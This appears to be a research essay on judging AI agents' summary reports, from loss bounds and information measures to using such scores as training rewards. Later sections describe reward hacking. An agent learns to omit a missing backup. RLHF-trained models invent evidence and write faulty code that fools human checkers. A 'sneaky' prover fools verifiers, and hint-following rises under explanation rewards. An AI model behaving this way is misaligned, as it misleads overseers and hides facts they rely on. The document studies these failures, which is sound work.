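One can describe a reader's goal as a second set of weights over the questions. Let v(q) be the weight the reader gives to question q and w(q) the sampler's weight, with each set adding up to 1. Let ℓ(q) be the loss on that question, from 0 for a right answer to 1 for a wrong one. The sampled loss is Σ w(q) × ℓ(q), and the reader's loss is

Σ v(q) × ℓ(q) = Σ (v(q)/w(q)) × w(q) × ℓ(q) ≤ ρ × Σ w(q) × ℓ(q),

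where ρ is the largest value of v(q)/w(q) over all questions. The reader therefore loses at most ρ times the sampled loss. This holds whenever losses are never negative, the sampler gives some weight to every question the reader cares about, and the proxy reader makes the same mistakes as the real one.

Suppose a report leads the reader to answer every question correctly except the one about the backup. The sampler that favours good news gives this question a weight of 0.05, so the sampled loss is 0.05. If a reader instead puts a weight of 0.5 on the backup and divides the rest in the sampler's proportions, the largest ratio of the reader's weights to the sampler's is 0.5/0.05 = 10. The bound is therefore 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which equals this reader's actual loss.

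In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. If the report fails only on whether the website is up, which has a weight of 0.2, the sampled loss is 0.2 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The same reader's actual loss is about 0.11.

When a reader may care about just one question and nobody knows which, equal weights give the best guarantee. Among n questions, at least one must have a weight of 1/n or less, so a reader who cares only about that question has a ratio of at least n. Equal weights keep the ratio at exactly n for every such reader. This guarantee is still weak, because with 100 questions the sampled loss must be no more than 0.05% to promise each of these readers an error rate of at most 5%. If a question has no weight, the ratio for a reader who cares only about that question is infinite, and there is no guarantee however many questions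 the evaluator draws.

The same scheme covers decisions that depend on answers to the questions. Suppose an engineer will go back to the old server if billing is down and the old server is still on. If the engineer answers both questions correctly, the decision is the same as with the full log, so the chance of a different decision is at most the sum of the two error rates. The sampler gives each question a weight of 0.05, so a sampled loss of 1% guarantees only that this chance is at most 20%.

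The choice of sources can also create a mismatch. An evaluator may test reports on all server moves equally, while readers mostly open a report when something has gone wrong. If 5% of moves fail and a reader looks only at those, the ratio is 20 even if the reader and the evaluator ask the same questions.

The bound also applies only to losses, not to uplift. Report B improved the manager's beliefs on average but made them worse on the four good facts. It would therefore harm a reader who cares only about those four, and no multiple of the positive average would reveal that harm.

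### When one report is better for every decision

The weights are unnecessary if one way of writing reports is at least as good as another for every possible decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studied this comparison for statistical experiments. Any rule for acting on an experiment's result produces a list of expected losses, one for each possible state of the world. Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of available actions, it can achieve every list of losses that the other can. He showed that the ordering is the same whether people minimise their average loss or their worst one.

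One report is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other, possibly adding random noise, without looking at the source again. A report that gives the exact number of running services is at least as good for everyone as one that only shows whether at least 38 are running, because a reader can work out the second from the first. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a report is at least as good as any garbling of it for every decision. He also proved the converse, that a report which is never better than another for any decision must be a garbling of it, but only for two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a new proof of an equivalence that Sherman and Stein had shown for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction.

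A more informative source is at least as good for every reader, but some readers gain nothing from it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, compares one reading of an instrument that is right three quarters of the time with two independent readings. The pair is more informative, because forgetting the second reading leaves the single one. But if two states are equally likely and the reader only has to guess which is true, the second reading is worthless. Two readings that agree support the same guess as the first, and two that disagree leave the states equally likely, so the guess is right 75% of the time either way. The second reading does matter to a manager who will wipe the old server only when at least 85% sure that a backup exists. One reading can raise the probability of a backup from 50% to 75%, while two that agree can raise it to 90%.

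Short reports usually can't be ranked in this way. Suppose Report A always answers the first four questions about the move and Report B always answers the last four. If the answers are independent, nobody can reconstruct one report from the other. Someone who needs to know about the website is better off with A, and someone who needs to know about the backup is better off with B. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight questions, and for any two of these choices, each includes a question the other leaves out, so none of the 70 reports ranks above another. A report becomes better for everyone only if it adds facts without removing any.

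*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) describes the same obstacle in comparing signals. A change that makes a signal more helpful for the current decision may blur a distinction between two states that matters only for another decision, so neither the original signal nor the changed one is better in general.

More pairs of signals can be ranked when fewer kinds of decisions are considered. Blackwell's 1953 paper includes a weaker ordering that covers only problems with a given number of possible actions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) discusses an ordering due to Lehmann for decisions in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states. One example is deciding how many engineers to call in, since the best number rises with the number of failed services. Lehmann's ordering can rank more pairs of signals than Blackwell's if higher signals consistently point to higher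 states. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which service has failed.

### Why the amount of information does not settle the matter

If no ranking exists, a report with more total information might still seem the safer choice. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which the report reduces uncertainty about the source. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely.

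Garbling a report can't increase its mutual information with the source, so if Blackwell's ordering ranks one report above another, the higher-ranked report has at least as much mutual information. But a report with more mutual information isn't necessarily better for every decision. According to *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023), this is true even if the report has more mutual information whatever the initial probabilities.

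Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example in which the signal with more information leads to worse decisions. Put in terms of the server, a move can go well, break billing or break the website. An engineer can prepare one repair in advance, for billing or for the website, and it helps only if that part has broken. The engineer sees one of two signals, each of which shows 0 or 1 equally often:

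| What the engineer sees | Move went well | Billing broken | Website broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 shows 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Signal 1 shows 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Signal 2 shows 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Signal 2 shows 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With Signal 1, the best plan is to prepare for billing after a 0 and for the website after a 1, which helps in half of all moves. With Signal 2, the best plan helps in only 3/8 of moves, even though Signal 2 carries about 0.66 bits of information about the outcome and Signal 1 only about 0.31. Much of Signal 2's extra information is about whether the move went well, and neither repair is useful when it did.

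### The claim that mutual information bounds the error on any task

Darrin and colleagues nevertheless propose mutual information as a measure of summary quality that needs no list of tasks. Write T for the source text, S for the summary and I(T; S) for the mutual information between them. A task is any question with finitely many possible answers that the source settles, such as whether a review is positive. The error rate is how often the answer that a reader predicts from the summary differs from the one in the source. They prove two bounds:

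error ≤ 1 − κ × exp(I(T; S)),

error ≥ D(I(T; S)).

Here D is a decreasing function from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information one needs to reproduce something with a given accuracy. D(I) is the lowest error rate achievable on the task with I units of information devoted entirely to it.

The upper bound assumes an ideal reader, who knows exactly how probable each pairing of source and summary is and always picks the most probable answer. This reader knows how often the agent mentions a missing backup, and so draws the right conclusion when the summary doesn't mention one. The bound therefore does not apply to a manager who misjudges the agent's habits. It also does not require the summary to be readable, and Darrin and colleagues warn that imperceptible artefacts could make a summary highly informative but unintelligible to people. Measures of usable information address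 this second problem by restricting what the reader can do.

The lower bound holds for every reader, even an ideal one, so a report with too little information must fail on some tasks. For example, naming which of 32 equally likely services failed first takes 5 bits of information. If the report has only 4 bits, the reader will name the wrong service at least about 10% of the time.

Everything about the upper bound depends on κ. Darrin and colleagues say that it lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the summaries. Their proof, in an appendix, has three main steps:

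1. The ideal reader's error rate is at most 1 − exp(−H(C | S)), where H(C | S) is the uncertainty about the answer C that remains after reading the summary.
2. The source determines the answer, so this uncertainty is no greater than H(T | S), the remaining uncertainty about the whole source.
3. H(T | S) equals H(T) − I(T; S), where H(T) is the total uncertainty about the source before reading.

Putting these together gives κ = exp(−H(T)). The constant is indeed the same for every summary, but it shrinks exponentially as the sources become richer. With information in bits, the upper bound amounts to

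error ≤ 1 − 2^(−remaining bits),

where the remaining bits are everything about the source that the report leaves open. An ideal reader never does worse than 50% on a yes/no question, so the bound is useful for such questions only if less than one bit of the whole source is missing. No ordinary summary comes close.

The server example shows that the bounds determine little. Suppose the log contains only the eight answers, each independent of the others and equally likely to be yes or no. The lower bound for each such question is then 0 if the report carries at least one bit.

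| Report | Mutual information | Upper bound on error | Actual error on the backup question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the backup answer | 1 bit | 99.2% | 0% |
| Report A | 4 bits | 93.8% | 50% |
| Report B | 4 bits | 93.8% | 0% |
| Everything except the backup answer | 7 bits | 50% | 50% |
| All eight answers | 8 bits | 0% | 0% |

Reports A and B get the same score and the same bounds, but a reader who needs the backup answer is wrong half the time with A and never with B. The seven-bit report is worse for this reader than the one-bit report. Darrin and colleagues write that greater mutual information corresponds to better expected prediction, but it improves the bound, and the actual error on a given task can still rise.

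### What the experiments found

Mutual information might still work as a practical score even if the bounds are loose. To estimate it, Darrin and colleagues convert sources and summaries into lists of numbers called embeddings and fit a statistical model to many pairs. The resulting estimates can't be used in the upper bound. For one summariser, the estimated remaining uncertainty about the source is −14.6. Negative values are possible for continuous quantities, but using this one in the bound would imply an error rate far below zero.

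In their main test, they ran the same classifiers on news articles and on summaries of them, and checked how often the labels agreed. The classifiers labelled each text's sentiment, policy area and emotion, and whether ChatGPT had written it. They also compared the embeddings of articles and summaries. The table shows how well three scores correlated with these results across summarisers. BERTScore compares the source and summary using a neural network's representations of their words, and ROUGE-L measures the sequences of words they share.

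| Test | Mutual information | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Policy area | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Written by ChatGPT or not | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Mutual information was a reasonable predictor, but BERTScore did better on all four classification tasks, though sometimes only slightly. Mutual information's large advantage on embeddings may come partly from the use of embeddings to estimate it. The results also vary with the analysis. For sentiment, the correlation is 0.65 in one appendix breakdown and −0.04 in another.

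The estimate had a Kendall's tau with human ratings of the systems in SummEval of 0.54 for relevance and 0.53 for consistency. Simple word overlap with a reference summary did slightly better, at 0.58 and 0.55. Darrin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they computed their score on different summaries from the ones people had rated.

Like the question-answering metrics, the score is more informative about systems than about individual reports. When Darrin and colleagues calculated it for single source-summary pairs, they found no interesting correlation with the tasks. They also advise against comparing summarisers tested on different collections, because the estimate depends on how varied the sources are.

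The choice of tasks also favours a positive result. Many sentences of an article reflect its sentiment and policy area, so a summary can lose a good deal and still get the same label. A positive correlation on four broad tasks is therefore weak evidence about readers who need a single fact, such as whether the agent took a backup.

### What a report can drop when all goals ignore the same changes

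In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) obtain a guarantee for unknown tasks by restricting which tasks can arise. They consider only tasks whose answers stay the same under certain changes to the source. For example, whether a photo contains a dog doesn't depend on its brightness. The user specifies these changes before compression but doesn't have to list the tasks.

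They measure the quality of a compressed version Z of a source X by the worst case over all permitted tasks Y:

worst excess loss = maximum over Y of (lowest loss predicting Y from Z − lowest loss predicting Y from X),

using the average logarithmic loss. The maximum looks impossible to calculate when nobody knows the tasks. But one permitted task is at least as hard as all the others, namely to identify the source up to the changes that don't matter. Dubois and colleagues call its answer the maximal invariant, M(X). A compressed version that preserves M(X) preserves everything that any permitted task could need.

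The theorem that follows gives the exact cost in bits. To keep the excess loss on every permitted task at or below δ, one needs on average

H(M(X)) − δ bits,

or none if δ is at least H(M(X)). Here H(M(X)) is the uncertainty about the maximal invariant. Accepting one more bit of loss on the worst task saves exactly one bit of length.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. If no task depends on the order of n flips, storing the number of heads is enough, and that takes a number of bits proportional to log n instead of n. Similarly, if each of the 40 services is equally likely to be up or down, a full list takes 40 bits, while the number running takes about 3.7. That number is enough if every reader cares only about how many are running. But a reader who wants to know whether billing is running can't tell from "39 of 40 are running."

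The gains can be large in practice. Dubois and colleagues built an image compressor from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, so that it keeps roughly what a caption would describe. They tested it on eight image collections not used to build it. For ImageNet, the files were 1,104 times smaller than JPEG files, and classifiers using them were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a strong model that saw the full images. For the other collections, the files were 7 to 150 times smaller than JPEG files. Accuracy was usually close to that of the full-image model, though on tissue scans it was 80.9% compared with 82.6%.

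The choice of permitted changes greatly affects length. On images of handwritten digits, three choices that all preserved the digit's identity led to 185, 79 and 5.7 bits per image. The most aggressive choice is the best for anyone who only wants the digit, but the worst for someone who later wants to study the handwriting.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this risk. If the tasks change, the discarded information can't be recovered. Images compressed to keep only what a caption would mention may be useless for tracing the outlines of objects. The method is also harder to apply to agents' reports than to photos, because people already know many harmless changes to photos. A security auditor may need the timestamps and the order of file searches from a report on a server move, even though both look safe to drop.

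### One probability for many different costs

Readers can also have the same question but different costs. Suppose that in another move the agent did take a backup but could not test it. Keeping the old server costs 1 unit, and wiping it when the backup doesn't work costs L units. A reader who believes the backup works with probability p should wipe the old server if (1 − p) × L is less than 1:

| Cost of wiping without a working backup | Wipe if the probability is above |
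|---|---|
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |

If the writer says only that "the backup probably works", none of the three readers can tell whether to wipe the server. If the writer gives a probability of 93%, which doesn't require knowing what each reader stands to lose, the first two can wipe the server and the third should keep it.

This works if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that backups with a stated probability of 93% work in 93% of cases. In those cases, the average loss from any action is

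0.93 × (loss if the backup works) + 0.07 × (loss if it doesn't),

which is exactly what the reader calculates. Choosing the action with the lowest result is therefore the best use of the stated probability, whatever the losses are.

A report can be calibrated and still be too vague to be useful. If 80% of backups work, an agent that always states 80% is calibrated, but it doesn't help readers tell which backups will work. In 2021, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced a stronger standard, the *omnipredictor*. This is a single set of predictions that readers can adapt to any loss in a large class with a simple adjustment. The adapted predictions must do nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen comparison set, even if that rule was picked for that particular loss. They showed that predictions can meet this standard for a broad class of losses if they are calibrated within many overlapping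 groups of cases as well as overall.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed *decision calibration* in the same year, for predictions with several possible outcomes. It requires only that readers who choose among a limited number of actions can use the predictions to estimate their average losses correctly. Full calibration is very hard to check when there are many outcomes, because the number of possible forecasts grows quickly. Decision calibration requires far less data because it ignores errors that don't affect any of these readers' estimates.

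Both results apply when the writer knows which outcome the reader cares about but not what the reader would lose by being wrong about it. The writer no longer has to guess those losses, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes the report should cover. For example, a well-calibrated probability that the backup works doesn't help a reader who wants to know about billing.

### Preparing for the worst reader in a class

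An evaluator who can list the plausible goals but not say how likely each one is can judge a report by the reader it serves worst. If V is the class of goals, the writer chooses the report R that minimises

maximum over v in V of Σ v(q) × ℓ(R, q).

*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) connects this rule to a natural condition on people's choices between sources of information, roughly that mixing two acceptable options never produces an unacceptable one. Someone who meets this condition and never prefers a garbled version of a source to the original chooses as if they were considering finitely many possible decisions and judging each source by how much it helps with the decision where it helps least.

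The server reports show why mixtures can help. If the eight answers are independent and even, Report A leaves four kinds of single-question reader with an error rate of 50%, and Report B does the same for the other four. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, every reader gets the needed answer half the time and guesses otherwise, for an error rate of 25%. No other way of choosing four facts has a lower worst case. But this protection applies only before the toss. Once the agent has sent Report A, the reader who needs the backup answer still has to guess.

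The same reasoning gives the cost of a larger class. With m single-question readers and room for k facts, where k is at most m, rotating the facts at random gives every reader an error rate of (1 − k/m)/2:

| Readers in the class | Error rate with four facts | Facts needed for an error rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 10% | 5 |
| 8 | 25% | 8 |
| 20 | 40% | 18 |
| 100 | 48% | 90 |

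Length thus grows almost in proportion to the number of unrelated questions. It grows more slowly if the answers are related or if several readers need the same fact.

An evaluator who can't list the goals may still be willing to assume that no reader gives any question more than ten times its weight in the sampler. The worst such reader puts as much weight as possible on the questions with the highest losses, so this reader's loss is the average over the worst tenth of the sampler's weight. If a report fails only on the backup question, half of that tenth is the backup question, with a weight of 0.05 and a loss of 1, and the other half has no loss. The average is therefore 0.5, which matches the earlier bound. Reporting this worst-tenth loss next to the average score would show how badly a moderately unusual reader might fare. The worst-tenth loss never exceeds 1, and it can be much lower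 than ten times the average loss when the errors are spread evenly.

Somebody must still choose the class or the limit, and it should not be the writer. If the agent could choose, it would do best to name four readers who want to know about the website, the running services, the schedule and the budget, because Report A would then have a worst-case loss of zero. A company that runs its own servers can ask its finance officer, engineers and auditors what they need. A developer that sells the same agent to thousands of companies has to guess, or let each customer set the class.

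A worst-case rule also gives a rare reader's needs the same weight as a common reader's when deciding what to include. If one auditor needs the exact text of 20 error messages, including them would push out facts that everyone else reads. Dubois and colleagues suggest keeping one original copy of the data and using the compressed version for everything else. For agents, this means keeping the log for readers outside the class. If the report lists the questions it is meant to answer, those readers will know to consult the log.

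## What happens when the score becomes a training reward?

A set of questions good enough for comparing reports may still be unsafe for training the model that writes them. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps a reader, so the model learns to exploit gaps in the questions that would rarely affect the scores of ordinary reports.

### A fair test can be a bad reward

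The server move example has eight questions and room for four facts. Suppose the sampler builds its questions from phrases in the log, so it never produces the questions about the missing backup or the unchecked customer records. It produces the other six equally often.

An untrained agent that picks its four facts at random covers, on average, half of the six questions the sampler uses and half of all eight. The score is therefore an accurate estimate of how much the reports cover, even though the sampler leaves out two questions. If some agents could include more facts than others, the score would also rank them correctly.

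Once the score becomes the reward, facts about the backup and the customer records take up space and never earn anything. The agent learns to leave them out:

| | Facts picked at random | After training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the six sampled questions | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Share of all eight questions answered | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reports that mention the missing backup | 50% | 0% |

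The score goes up by a third, but the reports cover no more than before, and readers never learn about the missing backup. The gaps in the test were harmless at first only because the agent's choice of facts didn't depend on them.

The same applies to questions that the sampler rarely draws. The bound based on weight ratios still holds during training, but training moves the errors to questions with low weights, where the bound is weakest. Researchers have trained summarisers on question-answering rewards since 2019, and these summarisers can fail in this way too.

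### How counterfactual simulation training works

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use a proxy reader's predictions to reward explanations. The explanation is the target model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer. Reasoning is rewarded when it lets the reader predict the model's answer to a related question. Hase and Potts don't try to change what evidence the model relies on, so it can still defer to a professor's opinion, for example, as long as it states this in its reasoning.

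Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a pair of related questions. In one version of the method, a program plants a hint in the original question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the counterfactual is the same question without the hint. In the other version, a language model writes a more general counterfactual, for instance by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least".
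2. The target model answers both questions.
3. The proxy reader, which Hase and Potts call the simulator, predicts the answer to the counterfactual twice. One prediction uses the target's reasoning and answer to the original question, and the other uses only the answer.
4. If the reader is wrong despite having the reasoning, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites that reasoning. It tries up to ten times, until the reader gets the answer right.
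5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

Write x for the original question, r⁺ and y⁺ for reasoning and an answer that led to a correct prediction, and r⁻ and y⁻ for a pair that led to a wrong one. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a text, the loss is

loss = −R × log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)),

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. The weight R is 5 if the reasoning changed the reader's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Cases where the reader would have made the same prediction anyway count for less.

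The loss covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so training can also change what the model answers. To limit this, Hase and Potts add some of the counterfactual questions to the training data, with the answers the model already gives.

### Large gains on hints, small gains elsewhere

With hints, the reader's task is to tell whether the hint changed the answer. Hase and Potts score it by the geometric mean

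√(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of changed answers that the reader detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it recognises as such. With a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the score is 87%. A reader who always blames the hint has a specificity of zero, and so a score of zero.

Training with this score as the reward raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. A reader that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. Prompting alone raised the score much less. For a larger model, Qwen3-235B, the best prompt, which described the whole test, added about 11 points, while training added 36.

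In one example, a woman asks whether it was unacceptable to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model called the matter minor and answered "no". After training, the model called the act inconsiderate in its reasoning and concluded that it would answer "yes". It then said it would adjust its response to her perspective, and answered "no". A reader can now tell that the model would have answered "yes" without her opinion. Every question in the study had only two options, so when the model admits that a hint changed its answer, it also reveals what it would have answered otherwise.

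General counterfactuals were much harder. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the target model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so the reader could not rely on its own knowledge. Training raised the reader's accuracy by about 2 points across four datasets. On two of them, part of the gain came from the reasoning, whose contribution to accuracy grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. On the remaining two, which covered everyday ethics and law, the gain came from changes in the model's answers. Training brought no improvement on a fifth dataset, MMLU, which mainly tests factual knowledge.

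These results matter for unknown goals because hints and general counterfactuals are different *question families*, or kinds of test question, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between them. Training did transfer within the hint family. A smaller model trained on MMLU questions with hints improved by 47 points on medical exam questions with hints, and training also helped with hints that the model had never seen.

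Even a small change within the hint family was enough to block most of the gain. Some hints argue against an option, such as a fake comment in the question that marks it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B changed its answer almost as often for these hints (18% of the time) as for hints in favour of an option (22%). The score after training was very different:

| Hints used in training and testing | Score before | Score after |
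|---|---|---|
| In favour of an option | 34% | 72% |
| Against an option | 53% | 57% |

The model learned the rewarded training examples with negative hints perfectly, but this did not carry over to new questions that had the same hints and differed only in subject. Hase and Potts note that language models have long had trouble with negation, which may be the cause.

Their experiment that comes closest to the problem of unknown goals used an original question with no hint and a counterfactual that added one of several possible hints. To help the reader, the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a hint it had not seen. At test time it could not identify the relevant hint, and picking one of six at random would be right a sixth of the time. In principle, it could describe its response to all six, but this works only for a short, fixed list. Hase and Potts conclude that their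 method is less effective when the model cannot identify which features it should explain, and suggest that this may account for the small gains on general counterfactuals.

Similarly, an agent that reports on a server move can learn to disclose a missing backup if every training question is about backups, but this doesn't teach it to work out what the next reader will need.

### Rewards can change the behaviour they are meant to explain

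When explanations are scored, the true answers to the test questions depend on the model being trained, so the model can earn more reward by becoming easier to predict. In the extreme case, the bank's model from the earlier example rejects every applicant, and any reader can predict its decisions perfectly, whatever the explanation contains. A mild version of this occurred on the two datasets where the gain came from changed answers.

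Rewarding uplift instead of accuracy removes this incentive, because the explanation gets no credit for predictions that the reader could have made alone. But it creates the opposite one. Suppose a reader without an explanation assumes that hints never matter:

| Answers that hints change | Accuracy without an explanation | Accuracy with an honest one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
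| 20% | 80% | 100% | +20 points |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | +50 points |

The model most easily misled gets the highest reward, because its explanations can correct the most reader errors. Hase and Potts observed a version of this effect. Reasoning can correct the reader only when the reader would otherwise be wrong, and with hints this happens mainly when a hint has changed the model's answer. Giving these cases a large weight therefore rewards the model for following hints as well as for admitting that it did. A weight above 5 can make the model follow hints more often, while a weight of 5 kept the rate roughly constant in sufficiently large models. A lower weight sometimes led to both better predictions and less influence from hints.

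A safer design keeps the model's answers fixed and trains only its account of them. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied a method of this kind in *Introspective Coupling*. They recorded how a model's answers changed when they removed a cue from the input, and trained the model to describe these changes. A penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones.

Some drift remained, so the recorded descriptions no longer always fitted the model. Surprisingly, the model's own descriptions usually fitted its new behaviour better than its old. When the two behaviours called for different descriptions and the model gave one of them, it gave the one for the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the descriptions fitted the original model better than the current one.

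Guo and colleagues taught one model to answer nonsense questions while training its descriptions only on ordinary ones. In 90.5% of cases, the model then correctly described how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions. This is encouraging for developers who also train a model in other ways. But each model learned to describe only one kind of cue, so the study doesn't address transfer between question families.

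The length of the text can also change. Hase and Potts compared their rewriting method with pure reinforcement learning, in which the model generates eight attempts per question and training favours the successful ones. Both methods used the same reward:

| | With rewriting | Pure reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Score on unseen hints | 81% | About 67% |
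| Average words of reasoning, before and after | 137 → 133 | 137 → 187 |

Longer reasoning presumably mentions the decisive hint more often, so reinforcement learning favours length. The rewritten texts show that the extra words were unnecessary. Reading 50 more words takes a language model almost no effort, but it takes time from a manager who has only ten minutes, and the reward does not account for this. A length limit or penalty would prevent such growth, but it would also force the model to drop facts, and which ones it dropped would depend on the sampled questions.

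### Answering a question is easier than choosing what to report

*Would this change your answer?* compares two ways of training a model on the results of CHIVE, the procedure that finds odd behaviour and tests its causes by editing prompts. In both, the model receives one of its own conversations and answers a follow-up question. The two target models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B.

In the first kind of training, the model answers yes or no to whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and the correct answers come from experiments. After roughly 40,000 examples, both models predicted the effects of new edits much better. They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training, and on conversations from PETRI, a tool that automatically probes models for risky behaviour. On held-out CHIVE questions, they separated true claims from false ones about as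 well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside reader much more capable than the smaller model.

In the second kind, the question is only why the model behaved as it did. The model learned to reproduce the CHIVE investigator's report, which lists the suspected causes, the experiments that supported them and the causes that the experiments ruled out. Five proxy readers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then used the model's explanations to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from before training did not improve their predictions. Explanations from after training helped the weak readers but misled the strong ones, who could already infer much from the conversation. The trained models proposed specific causes with great confidence and were often wrong.

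The difference is especially clear for the smaller model when a user had added an opinion to a question. The table shows how often each trained model attributed its answer to that opinion:

| Model and training | When the opinion changed the answer | When it made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no questions | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, explanations | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes/no questions | 11% | 0% |
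| Qwen3.5-397B, explanations | 61% | 31% |

After training, the smaller model's explanations attributed its answers to the opinion almost regardless of whether the opinion had mattered. Before training, they had almost never mentioned it, so they were uninformative in both cases. A test limited to answers changed by an opinion would have shown a very large improvement. The larger model gave more useful explanations, but it answered "yes" to the direct question too rarely.

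The contrast between the two kinds of training supports the view that choosing what to report is harder than answering a question someone else has chosen. But the contrast may also reflect differences in the training data, because experiments verified every yes/no answer, while the investigator's reports may contain mistakes that the models learned to copy. The explanation training also used imitation, not a reward from a proxy reader, so it isn't evidence that such a reward would mislead strong readers too.

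*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had similar success with direct questions. It trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change the model's own answer, and if so, to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% without training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 58.1%, which suggests that Qwen used information about itself that Llama lacked. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage for the same pair of models, perhaps because its questions were much more varied, so both models were still learning how the target model generally behaves.

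Li and colleagues warn that people may come to rely too heavily on such self-descriptions, and that people must check them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Direct questions also help only readers who already suspect a problem.

### Do the gains reach people?

Hase and Potts used only language models as readers, so their results don't show whether people would predict the trained models any better. Two studies from 2024 tested human readers after the models were trained and got opposite results.

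Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people would approve of. They distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic reward that stands in for that person during training. They were concerned that training might raise the reward and lead people to judge more outputs correct without making more outputs correct.

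In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to judge it. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The table shows what changed after training (the last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after):

| Task and source of the reward | Human approval | Wrong human judgements | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
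|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For the passages, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent but false arguments. After training, the models wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for.

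The programming reward works like a fixed question sampler. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34. The reward's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between people. Even so, the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests its evaluators devised. The reward's agreement with people did not prevent this, because people also missed faults that simple tests don't reveal.

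The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models. It also gave people little time, but readers who choose a report over a log usually have little time too.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had more success with a reward that combined correctness with a weak reader's trust. A large model solved grade-school maths problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The large model played two roles:

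- In the helpful role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

In both roles, a solution with the wrong kind of answer for the role, however convincing, always received a lower reward than one with the right kind. Between rounds, Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, so it learned to detect the tricks that had led it to misjudge solutions.

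People with limited time then judged the solutions. As the models trained, people's accuracy rose on the helpful solutions and fell on the sneaky ones. Text that a small model could check was also easier for people to check. The same transfer makes the method risky, because it also produces a model that gets better at fooling people.

Training the model only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to evaluate. The helpful model kept its solutions readable but was somewhat less accurate, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

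This training helped people while Wen and colleagues' training misled them, probably because a known correct answer determined which solutions could earn a high reward and because the reader adapted to deception. A question-answering score has the first advantage, since the source determines the answer to each sampled question. But a maths problem poses only one question, whether the solution is right, and that question is known in advance. A question-answering score depends on which questions are sampled, and neither known answers nor a reader that adapts to deception would have added one about the missing backup.

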